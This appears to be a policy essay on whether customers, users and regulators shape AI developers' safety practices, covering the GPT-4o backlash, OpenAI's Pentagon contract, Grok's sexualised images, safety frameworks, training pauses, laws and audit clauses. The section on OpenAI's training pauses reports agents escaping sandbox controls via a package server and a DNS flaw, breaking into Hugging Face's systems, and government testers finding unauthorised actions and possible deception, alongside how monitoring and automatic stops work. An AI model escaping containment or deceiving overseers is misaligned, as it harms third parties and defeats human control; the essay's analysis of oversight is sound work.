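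It is doubtful that bringing back GPT-4o made people safer. OpenAI had listed reduced "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety in GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. On that view, the strength of the protest was itself a sign of danger. But some users had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and its abrupt removal harmed them, whether or not it helped lonely users.

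OpenAI restored GPT-4o but soon limited its use. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes how this became a new grievance.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 15 days. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. That figure probably understates the demand, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The protests continued, and Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, but this time OpenAI went ahead and removed the model on 13 February. Users had kept it in ChatGPT for about six more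 months, and OpenAI says their feedback also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

### Leaving ChatGPT over the Pentagon

OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military systems on 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ended in a government-wide ban. An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, and a Reddit post about the deal drew 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

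Many people also uninstalled ChatGPT. US uninstalls rose 295% in a day, and Anthropic's Claude became the most popular app in Apple's US store, according to data from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). On 2 March, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

ChatGPT lost few of its users, though. Its daily US users fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but the total was only 2% lower than a week earlier. A small loss for ChatGPT could be a large gain for Claude because ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing professor, said OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" just afterwards while Anthropic's rose sharply (Robert H.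 Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (2026)).

Paying customers may have moved more. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, followed 2,439 people who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. By 30 June 2026, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% only ChatGPT. Among the 40,857 who had been paying only for ChatGPT, 80.4% still were. Better products could explain much of this shift. ChatGPT's share of the app market was falling well before the Pentagon deal, from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to TechRadar, Claude's sudden rise in another measure, the visits that chatbots send to websites, had begun to slow by April.

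OpenAI changed the contract wording within three days. The original text, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Axios pointed out that this did not cover location records, browsing histories and financial details that the government could buy from data brokers. The wording announced on 2 March bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and expressly covers commercially acquired data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a further agreement.

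The new wording closed a gap, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room to argue that incidental collection is allowed. The two sides had not formally signed the amendment when Axios reported it. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting explanations had raised further questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted. Users can't check how the models are used because the work is classified, but OpenAI says it can because the models run in the cloud with its own monitoring software.

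Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the deal and admitted that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI probably would not have reopened a new contract so soon without the backlash, but its employees were also questioning the agreement at the time, as The Decoder noted. OpenAI was already losing market share, which King's research suggests makes companies more likely to concede. The change required fairly little of OpenAI, since the Pentagon said it had never intended to spy on Americans and OpenAI kept the contract.

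### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. Around the end of 2025, people used it to turn ordinary photographs of others, sometimes children, into near-naked pictures without their consent. Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics examined images Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% of those showing people depicted them in "minimal attire".

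The company's response came in stages, while governments were threatening to act:

- On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. The next day X limited image generation to paying users, but the separate Grok app still offered it free (Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026)). The British prime minister's office said this turned unlawful images into "a premium service".
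- Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's global revenue.
- On 14 January X announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. They applied only where such images are illegal, as Crowell & Moring noted.

The company left the feature on wherever it was legal, which is the best evidence that the law mattered more than users' disgust. A company trying to win back offended customers would have had little reason to do that.

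Grok did not obviously lose customers during the backlash over its sexualized images. Its share of the US chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). The journalist Kantrowitz (2026) observed that downloads surged just as news of the images broke. An analyst told Reuters that promotion on X was probably the main cause of Grok's growth. The scandal therefore may not have attracted many users, but it didn't drive enough away to stop the rise. Monthly downloads then fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, after Grok's image generation was restricted (Social Media Today). Some people may have left because Grok would no longer make the sexualized images.

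The people in the photographs often weren't customers, so they couldn't cancel a subscription. Even the regulators got only part of what they wanted. In February Reuters found that the Grok chatbot would still produce such images when asked. In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law, after X tightened its age checks for pornography (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)).

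### What the protests changed

| Case | What the company changed | Kind of change | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | Restored the earlier version and promised new tests | Product behaviour, and some development practice | OpenAI's own monitoring |
| Removal of GPT-4o | Restored it for paying users for six months | Product behaviour | None obvious |
| Pentagon agreement | Added limits on domestic surveillance | Contract terms | Objections from staff |
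| Grok images | Restricted image editing in some places | Product behaviour | Regulators, probably the main cause |

Of the changes in the table, OpenAI's promised tests for flattery came closest to altering how it develops models. These tests concern how a model talks to people, and OpenAI already had separate tests for whether a model could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. None of the changes involved protecting model weights, limiting the use of models inside the company or slowing development.

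Users rarely have an occasion to protest about safety practices. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, ChatGPT worked as usual the next morning. YipitData's figures stop at 30 June, so they can't show whether subscribers left over the incident. A fair test would follow the same panel through the autumn and compare cancellations at OpenAI with those at rivals. It would also have to allow for the effect of new models, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

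### Pressure for less caution

Users notice when a chatbot refuses a request. Suppose a safeguard wrongly refuses 100,000 harmless users in a month and stops 20 others from getting help with a serious crime. If 2% of the wrongly refused users cancel a $20 monthly subscription, the developer loses $480,000 a year. The people those 20 crimes would have harmed never learn that the safeguard protected them, so they can't reward the developer by subscribing.

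OpenAI has responded to this kind of pressure. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, recounts that in October 2025 Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and announced a version that could behave more like GPT-4o. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it promised further work on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses".

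Users also object to limits unrelated to safety. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, found that Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release in its data that made opinion worse, and that new weekly usage limits were a prominent complaint. A developer that looks only at satisfaction scores could mistake anger about a usage limit for anger about a safeguard.

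Some complaints about refusals are justified. A model that won't discuss medication doses with a nurse is less useful and makes no one safer. The best fix is a safeguard that distinguishes the nurse from someone planning a poisoning, but making the model refuse less often overall takes less work and pleases users just as quickly. Outsiders could tell which fix a developer had chosen if it published, after each update, how often the model refuses harmless requests and how often it helps with dangerous ones.

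## How far the pressure reaches into frontier model development

The six kinds of safety practice range from how a developer stores a customer's prompts to whether it trains a stronger model. Business customers have clearly influenced how developers store prompts. Any influence on whether developers train stronger models is much harder to trace, even in 2026, when OpenAI twice paused training of its most capable models.

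### Data, product security and safeguards on use

Business customers got OpenAI to stop training on their API data by default and Anthropic to stop requiring that it keep their records, though competition probably helped both times. Customers also ask for proof of product security, and the frontier developers have the certificates that customers request. It is unclear whether any developer improved its security to get one.

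Outsiders have pushed developers both to tighten and to loosen safeguards on how their models are used. Regulators got xAI to restrict Grok's image editing, while the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two of its limits. The strictest safeguards have mostly come from the developers' own rules. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added new filters against biological-weapons questions because its tests could no longer rule out that the model would give a novice serious help. Anthropic's frontier safety framework called for the filters, and no customer is known to have asked for them.

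### Where frontier safety frameworks came from

A frontier safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The developer names a dangerous ability, describes how it will test for that ability, and lists the protections it must have before it further develops or deploys a model that has it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, drawing on ideas from the evaluators who later became METR. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

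Days after Google DeepMind's framework appeared, the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul at which 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

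Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' frameworks, note that new laws increasingly base reporting duties on such frameworks. The Seoul summit probably led companies such as Meta and Amazon to write theirs, but it can't have prompted the first three. Governments had some influence on those too, since Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its own summit in November 2023. Customers and insurers had no visible influence on any of the frameworks.

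The Seoul commitments had no penalties, and companies can rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it removed that commitment, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful competitors continued. It promised instead to issue regular risk reports and publish safety goals, and said it would still consider a delay if it led the field and saw a serious risk of catastrophe.

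Anthropic made this change the same week it refused the Pentagon's terms. Days later, Claude became the most popular app in Apple's US store. Users were rewarding Anthropic for its limits on surveillance and weapons just as it gave up its promise to stop training, which most of them had probably never heard of.

OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, added in April 2025, that lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A competitor's release can therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standard without any customer objecting.

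### Testing before release

Governments have asked for pre-release testing more than anyone else. Seven AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models internally and externally before release, and several now give government testers early access (see *Governments as customers*). Business customers mostly test whether a model does their own work well. A bank, for example, has little reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

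The clearest recent change was in how OpenAI protected its model Astra, and the company's own rule explains it best. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at that level during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The rule didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra on 3 September.

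Government testers have also found problems that a customer would probably have missed. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine hacking evaluation and shown signs of possible deception, according to an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai (刘, 2026, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

### Protection of model weights

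A developer has its own reasons to protect its weights, because a thief could sell the same model without paying to train it. But most of the harm from a theft would fall on people other than the developer and its customers, so customers have little reason to pay for stronger protection.

Governments have again made most of the public demands. The promises companies made to the White House in 2023 covered the security of unreleased model weights, and the 2026 testing framework requires a secure environment while the government reviews a model. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, described five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Buyers and lawmakers could then ask for a specific level instead of "good security".

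Anthropic's framework led to a large improvement in May 2025. Along with new filters for Opus 4, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve sensitive access and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It may have had good technical reasons, but if it had promised a customer the original standard, it would have needed that customer's consent to change it.

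Cloud companies could demand more than other buyers. Amazon and Google run Claude on their own servers, and Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its servers, so the theft of a model from one of their data centres would be partly their fault. Their contracts with the developers are private. The contracts may require strong protection for the copies the cloud companies run, but that wouldn't necessarily protect the copies on a developer's research computers.

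### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed an accident in its own research systems. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged information by writing files to an internal server for software packages. The models also used that server to reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a research model OpenAI never planned to release did most of this.

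On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited that incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as signs of growing risk. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some of this work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools during training, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. 刘 reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

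The monitoring detected another escape on 20 September. An agent training on a search task exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches website names to addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job for two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent places.

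During that pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the controls that followed. They divide a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before it moves from one to the next.

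- Research: OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models keep trying to break out. If monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet, it stops the job automatically. A central system can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output stops if that system fails.
- Internal use: Staff use the model for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company calls the move a major change in risk.
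- Release: OpenAI runs more safety tests, uses outside testers for its most capable models, and investigates misuse after release.

The automatic stop matters more than the 35 seconds, because in September people at OpenAI looked at the problem for more than two hours before the job ended. If detection takes as long as it did in September, the new system should end a similar escape in about 16 minutes.

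Neither OpenAI's stated reasons for the pauses nor press accounts of them include a demand from a customer or insurer. Someone may have made one privately, but it would have had to put a lot of revenue at stake. Suppose the monitored work uses $1 billion of computing a year, so that monitoring costs $200 million. With a one-in-ten chance that buyers would notice and punish the absence of monitoring, and the 42% margin used earlier, those buyers would have to account for about $4.8 billion in annual revenue before their pressure alone made monitoring worthwhile. That is nearly a fifth of OpenAI's annualized second-quarter revenue.

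Lawmakers' threats are a more plausible outside cause. On 23 July two members of the House introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). OpenAI's central stopping system does something similar. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported the August slowdown alongside Senator Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). But the accidents that alarmed lawmakers also gave OpenAI good reasons to act, so the timing doesn't show whether it was responding to the accidents or to the threats.

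Sceptics also suggested that a safety pause could be an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell the difference. OpenAI had commercial reasons not to stop. Its revenue grew 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and some investors were disappointed that it wasn't catching up with Anthropic. The best explanation for both pauses is still that OpenAI had found failures in its own systems that worried its managers.

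### What the law explains

Two laws now cover parts of frontier development that customers rarely ask about. They work differently, so a change that follows one may not be due to the other at all.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Developers that sign the code must write one and share it with the EU's AI Office |
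| Internal use | Developers must assess catastrophic risks and send the state summaries | The code covers development, but the act largely exempts research before a model reaches the market |
| Incidents | Usually report to the state within 15 days | Report a serious security breach to the AI Office within five days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

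A $1 million fine under California's law is about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion. California's law therefore relies more on publicity than the EU's, which can make a breach expensive. Neither law sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop training.

Both laws have affected OpenAI's paperwork. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match the California law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. According to the new framework, the older one may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

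This division helps separate the causes. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework because of the two laws, but it gave Astra stronger safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, which predates both laws. EU enforcement, which began only 16 days before the August announcement, may have made OpenAI more careful, but OpenAI had started strengthening its monitoring after the July accident. Keeping the stricter promises in a separate document may also make them harder to enforce, although California bars false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

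### The case for reach

Customers could still gain influence over development. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they increasingly depend on business revenue. Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. At a 42% margin, losing one such customer would cost Anthropic about $930 million a year in profit. Delaying a model at a cost of $300 million could therefore be worthwhile if there were more than about a one-in-three chance that the customer would notice Anthropic's refusal to delay and leave.

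Developers also compete on trust. A company that has just told customers to let its agents into their email and source code can't easily dismiss news that its agents broke into someone else's servers. Buyers can treat how it runs its research as evidence of how carefully it will run their service.

Large cloud companies have the most varied influence because they supply computing power, resell the models and own shares in the developers. Microsoft once had a formal say in OpenAI's releases through a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models before release. But in 2022 Microsoft, the partner in the best position to insist on caution, tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users in India before the board had approved it, as the company eventually confirmed.

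Even the largest customers may not push developers toward safety. In 2025 Anthropic's biggest customers included the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which compete by offering the strongest models as soon as possible. They could threaten to leave, but would be more likely to do so over a delay than over a rushed release.

### Where the case breaks down

The July accident shows a more basic limit on buyer pressure. Customers couldn't refuse to buy the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had no plans to sell it. A developer can still benefit from a model it doesn't sell by using it for its own research. OpenAI has had as many as 10,000 agents work together on one mathematical problem, and similar teams could help it develop its next model.

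Customers could still punish the developer by cancelling other products, but only if they learn about the incident. The Hugging Face incident involved another company's servers, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. The September escape ended with one question to a chatbot, so customers would have had almost no way to learn of it if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it.

Switching suppliers may not help either. Anthropic disclosed three intrusions during its own safety tests in July, and the British testers found unauthorised behaviour in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A bank that left OpenAI for Anthropic over these accidents would have moved to a company with a similar problem. OpenAI also had more demand than it could serve. In September it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra used so much computing power (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes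 on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI could therefore lose some customers and sell the computing capacity they had used to others.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give customers another choice but don't necessarily make development safer. A bank can run one on its own servers and keep control of its data. But once it has the files, it has no ongoing contract it can use to influence how the publisher trains the next version. If frontier developers slow down to meet customers' demands, some buyers may move to open models that have caught up.

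Many victims aren't the developer's customers. The July agents harmed Hugging Face and, according to a Reuters report cited by Tech Policy Press, a client of the company Modal. Insurers cap their policies, so they have little reason to protect such victims. Staff can see unreleased models, but they may have to risk their jobs to object.

These limits affect some practices more than others. Customers are unlikely to get a developer to pause for months, but they might get it to keep following an easy precaution it has already adopted, and to show proof that it does. That could be worthwhile, because developers have changed their frameworks when circumstances became inconvenient.

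### Audits, shared terms and notices

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that the former OpenAI policy adviser Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, wants outside auditors to examine frontier developers as well as their finished models. Auditors would look at a company's security, internal use and how its managers make safety decisions. AVERI proposes four assurance levels. The first resembles today's best outside testing, with limited time and access. Higher levels give auditors more access and rely less on what the company tells them, and the fourth would be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states.

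Grades would help buyers because "independently audited" can describe very different audits. A bank could ask for level 1 this year and level 2 in two years, which would give the developer time to prepare. AVERI wants the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon. Buyers should still ask who picked and paid the auditor.

A House bill introduced in July would also require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A contract can reduce that risk by giving the auditor full access and the customer only a short finding.

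Shared contract terms would save both sides work, as the banks' joint negotiation over data retention did. A trade association could publish a standard safety clause that any bank could choose to use. Smaller banks would benefit most, since they can't afford lawyers who understand model training.

A duty to give notice is probably the easiest term to win, because it leaves training decisions to the developer. California already requires large developers to publish and explain any material change to their framework within 30 days. But their incident reports go to the state, and customers may never see them. A contract could require the developer to tell customers directly about incidents within a few days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Customers could then promptly ask questions or delay a new purchase.

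### A clause that a bank could demand

A bank could combine these ideas in one clause about internal use:

> Before your staff use a model outside a sealed research environment, you will complete a written safety review of it. This applies to every model your published safety framework covers, including models you don't plan to sell. You will tell us within five working days if you skip a review, if a model escapes its test environment, or if you weaken the framework. An assessor we both accept will check your compliance every six months. If you break this clause, we may end the contract without penalty.

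The assessor would start with a list of every model staff had used and the date each one left the research environment. System logs record who used a model and when, so the assessor could compare each model's first use with the date of its review. The assessor should check every model, because a sample could miss a skipped review and a full check would take little longer.

A dishonest developer might leave a model off the list. To catch this, the assessor could compare the computing time that the listed models used with the bills from cloud companies. If the list accounts for 900,000 hours of chip time and the bills show 1.2 million, the developer has to explain the other 300,000. For the developer's own data centres, the assessor could use electricity records instead. The assessor could also interview a few engineers privately to check both the list and the incident reports.

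The bank would receive a page stating whether the developer had complied, with no technical secrets. The assessor could confirm that a review took place before internal use, but not that the reviewers reached the right decision. The clause would make it harder for a developer to skip the review quietly when a deadline was close, but it wouldn't stop the developer from training a dangerous model inside the sealed environment.

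OpenAI already requires a review before internal use, so the clause would mainly add outside checking and notice. If those additions cost $10 million a year and the assessor caught 80% of breaches, buyers who together spent about $30 million a year could make compliance worthwhile for a developer with a 42% margin. Fourteen of Anthropic's average large customers together spend that much. They would have to be willing to leave, and threatening to do so together could raise antitrust problems.

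### Antitrust limits on joint pressure

US antitrust law forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and victims can sue for triple damages. Banks can generally discuss security risks with each other and help draft a voluntary model contract clause. But if eight banks agree that none of them will buy from a developer that rejects the clause, a court might treat that as a group boycott. It is safer for each bank to decide separately whether to use the clause and what to do if the developer refuses it.

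Developers face a greater antitrust risk if they agree to slow down together. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, Siddiqui reports. Customers would get new models later and might pay more for the old ones, harms antitrust law is meant to prevent. A good motive doesn't necessarily help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that a group can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

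On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would create a limited antitrust exemption. Companies could share information about defined AI security risks and coordinate limited delays or restrictions to reduce them. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing, and courts could stop conduct that harmed competition or increased the risks (PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*). The bill would leave the rules on price-fixing and monopolies in place.

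The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, emphasises Chinese theft of models and "distillation", in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Representative Bob Latta proposed similar wording for the defence bill. His proposal, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, covers "2 or more non-Federal entities" and not just AI developers, so a group of banks might qualify, but only if it acted solely to reduce the security risks that the law defines. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

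Opponents worry that developers would use safety as cover for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. A joint pause could protect the leading companies from each other while they kept selling their existing models. Supporters can answer that without an exemption, the most careful developer has to choose between falling behind and risking a lawsuit. The notice requirement and the courts' power to intervene would reduce the danger of abuse, but judges would need enough technical knowledge to recognise when a delay had gone on too long.

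Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Banks could request one by submitting their shared clause and explaining how each bank would decide whether to adopt it. One expert cited the engineers' case as a reason for regulators not to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. On that view, the Justice Department could approve a clause that helps buyers compare suppliers, but would find it much harder to approve an agreement among the suppliers to stop competing for six months.
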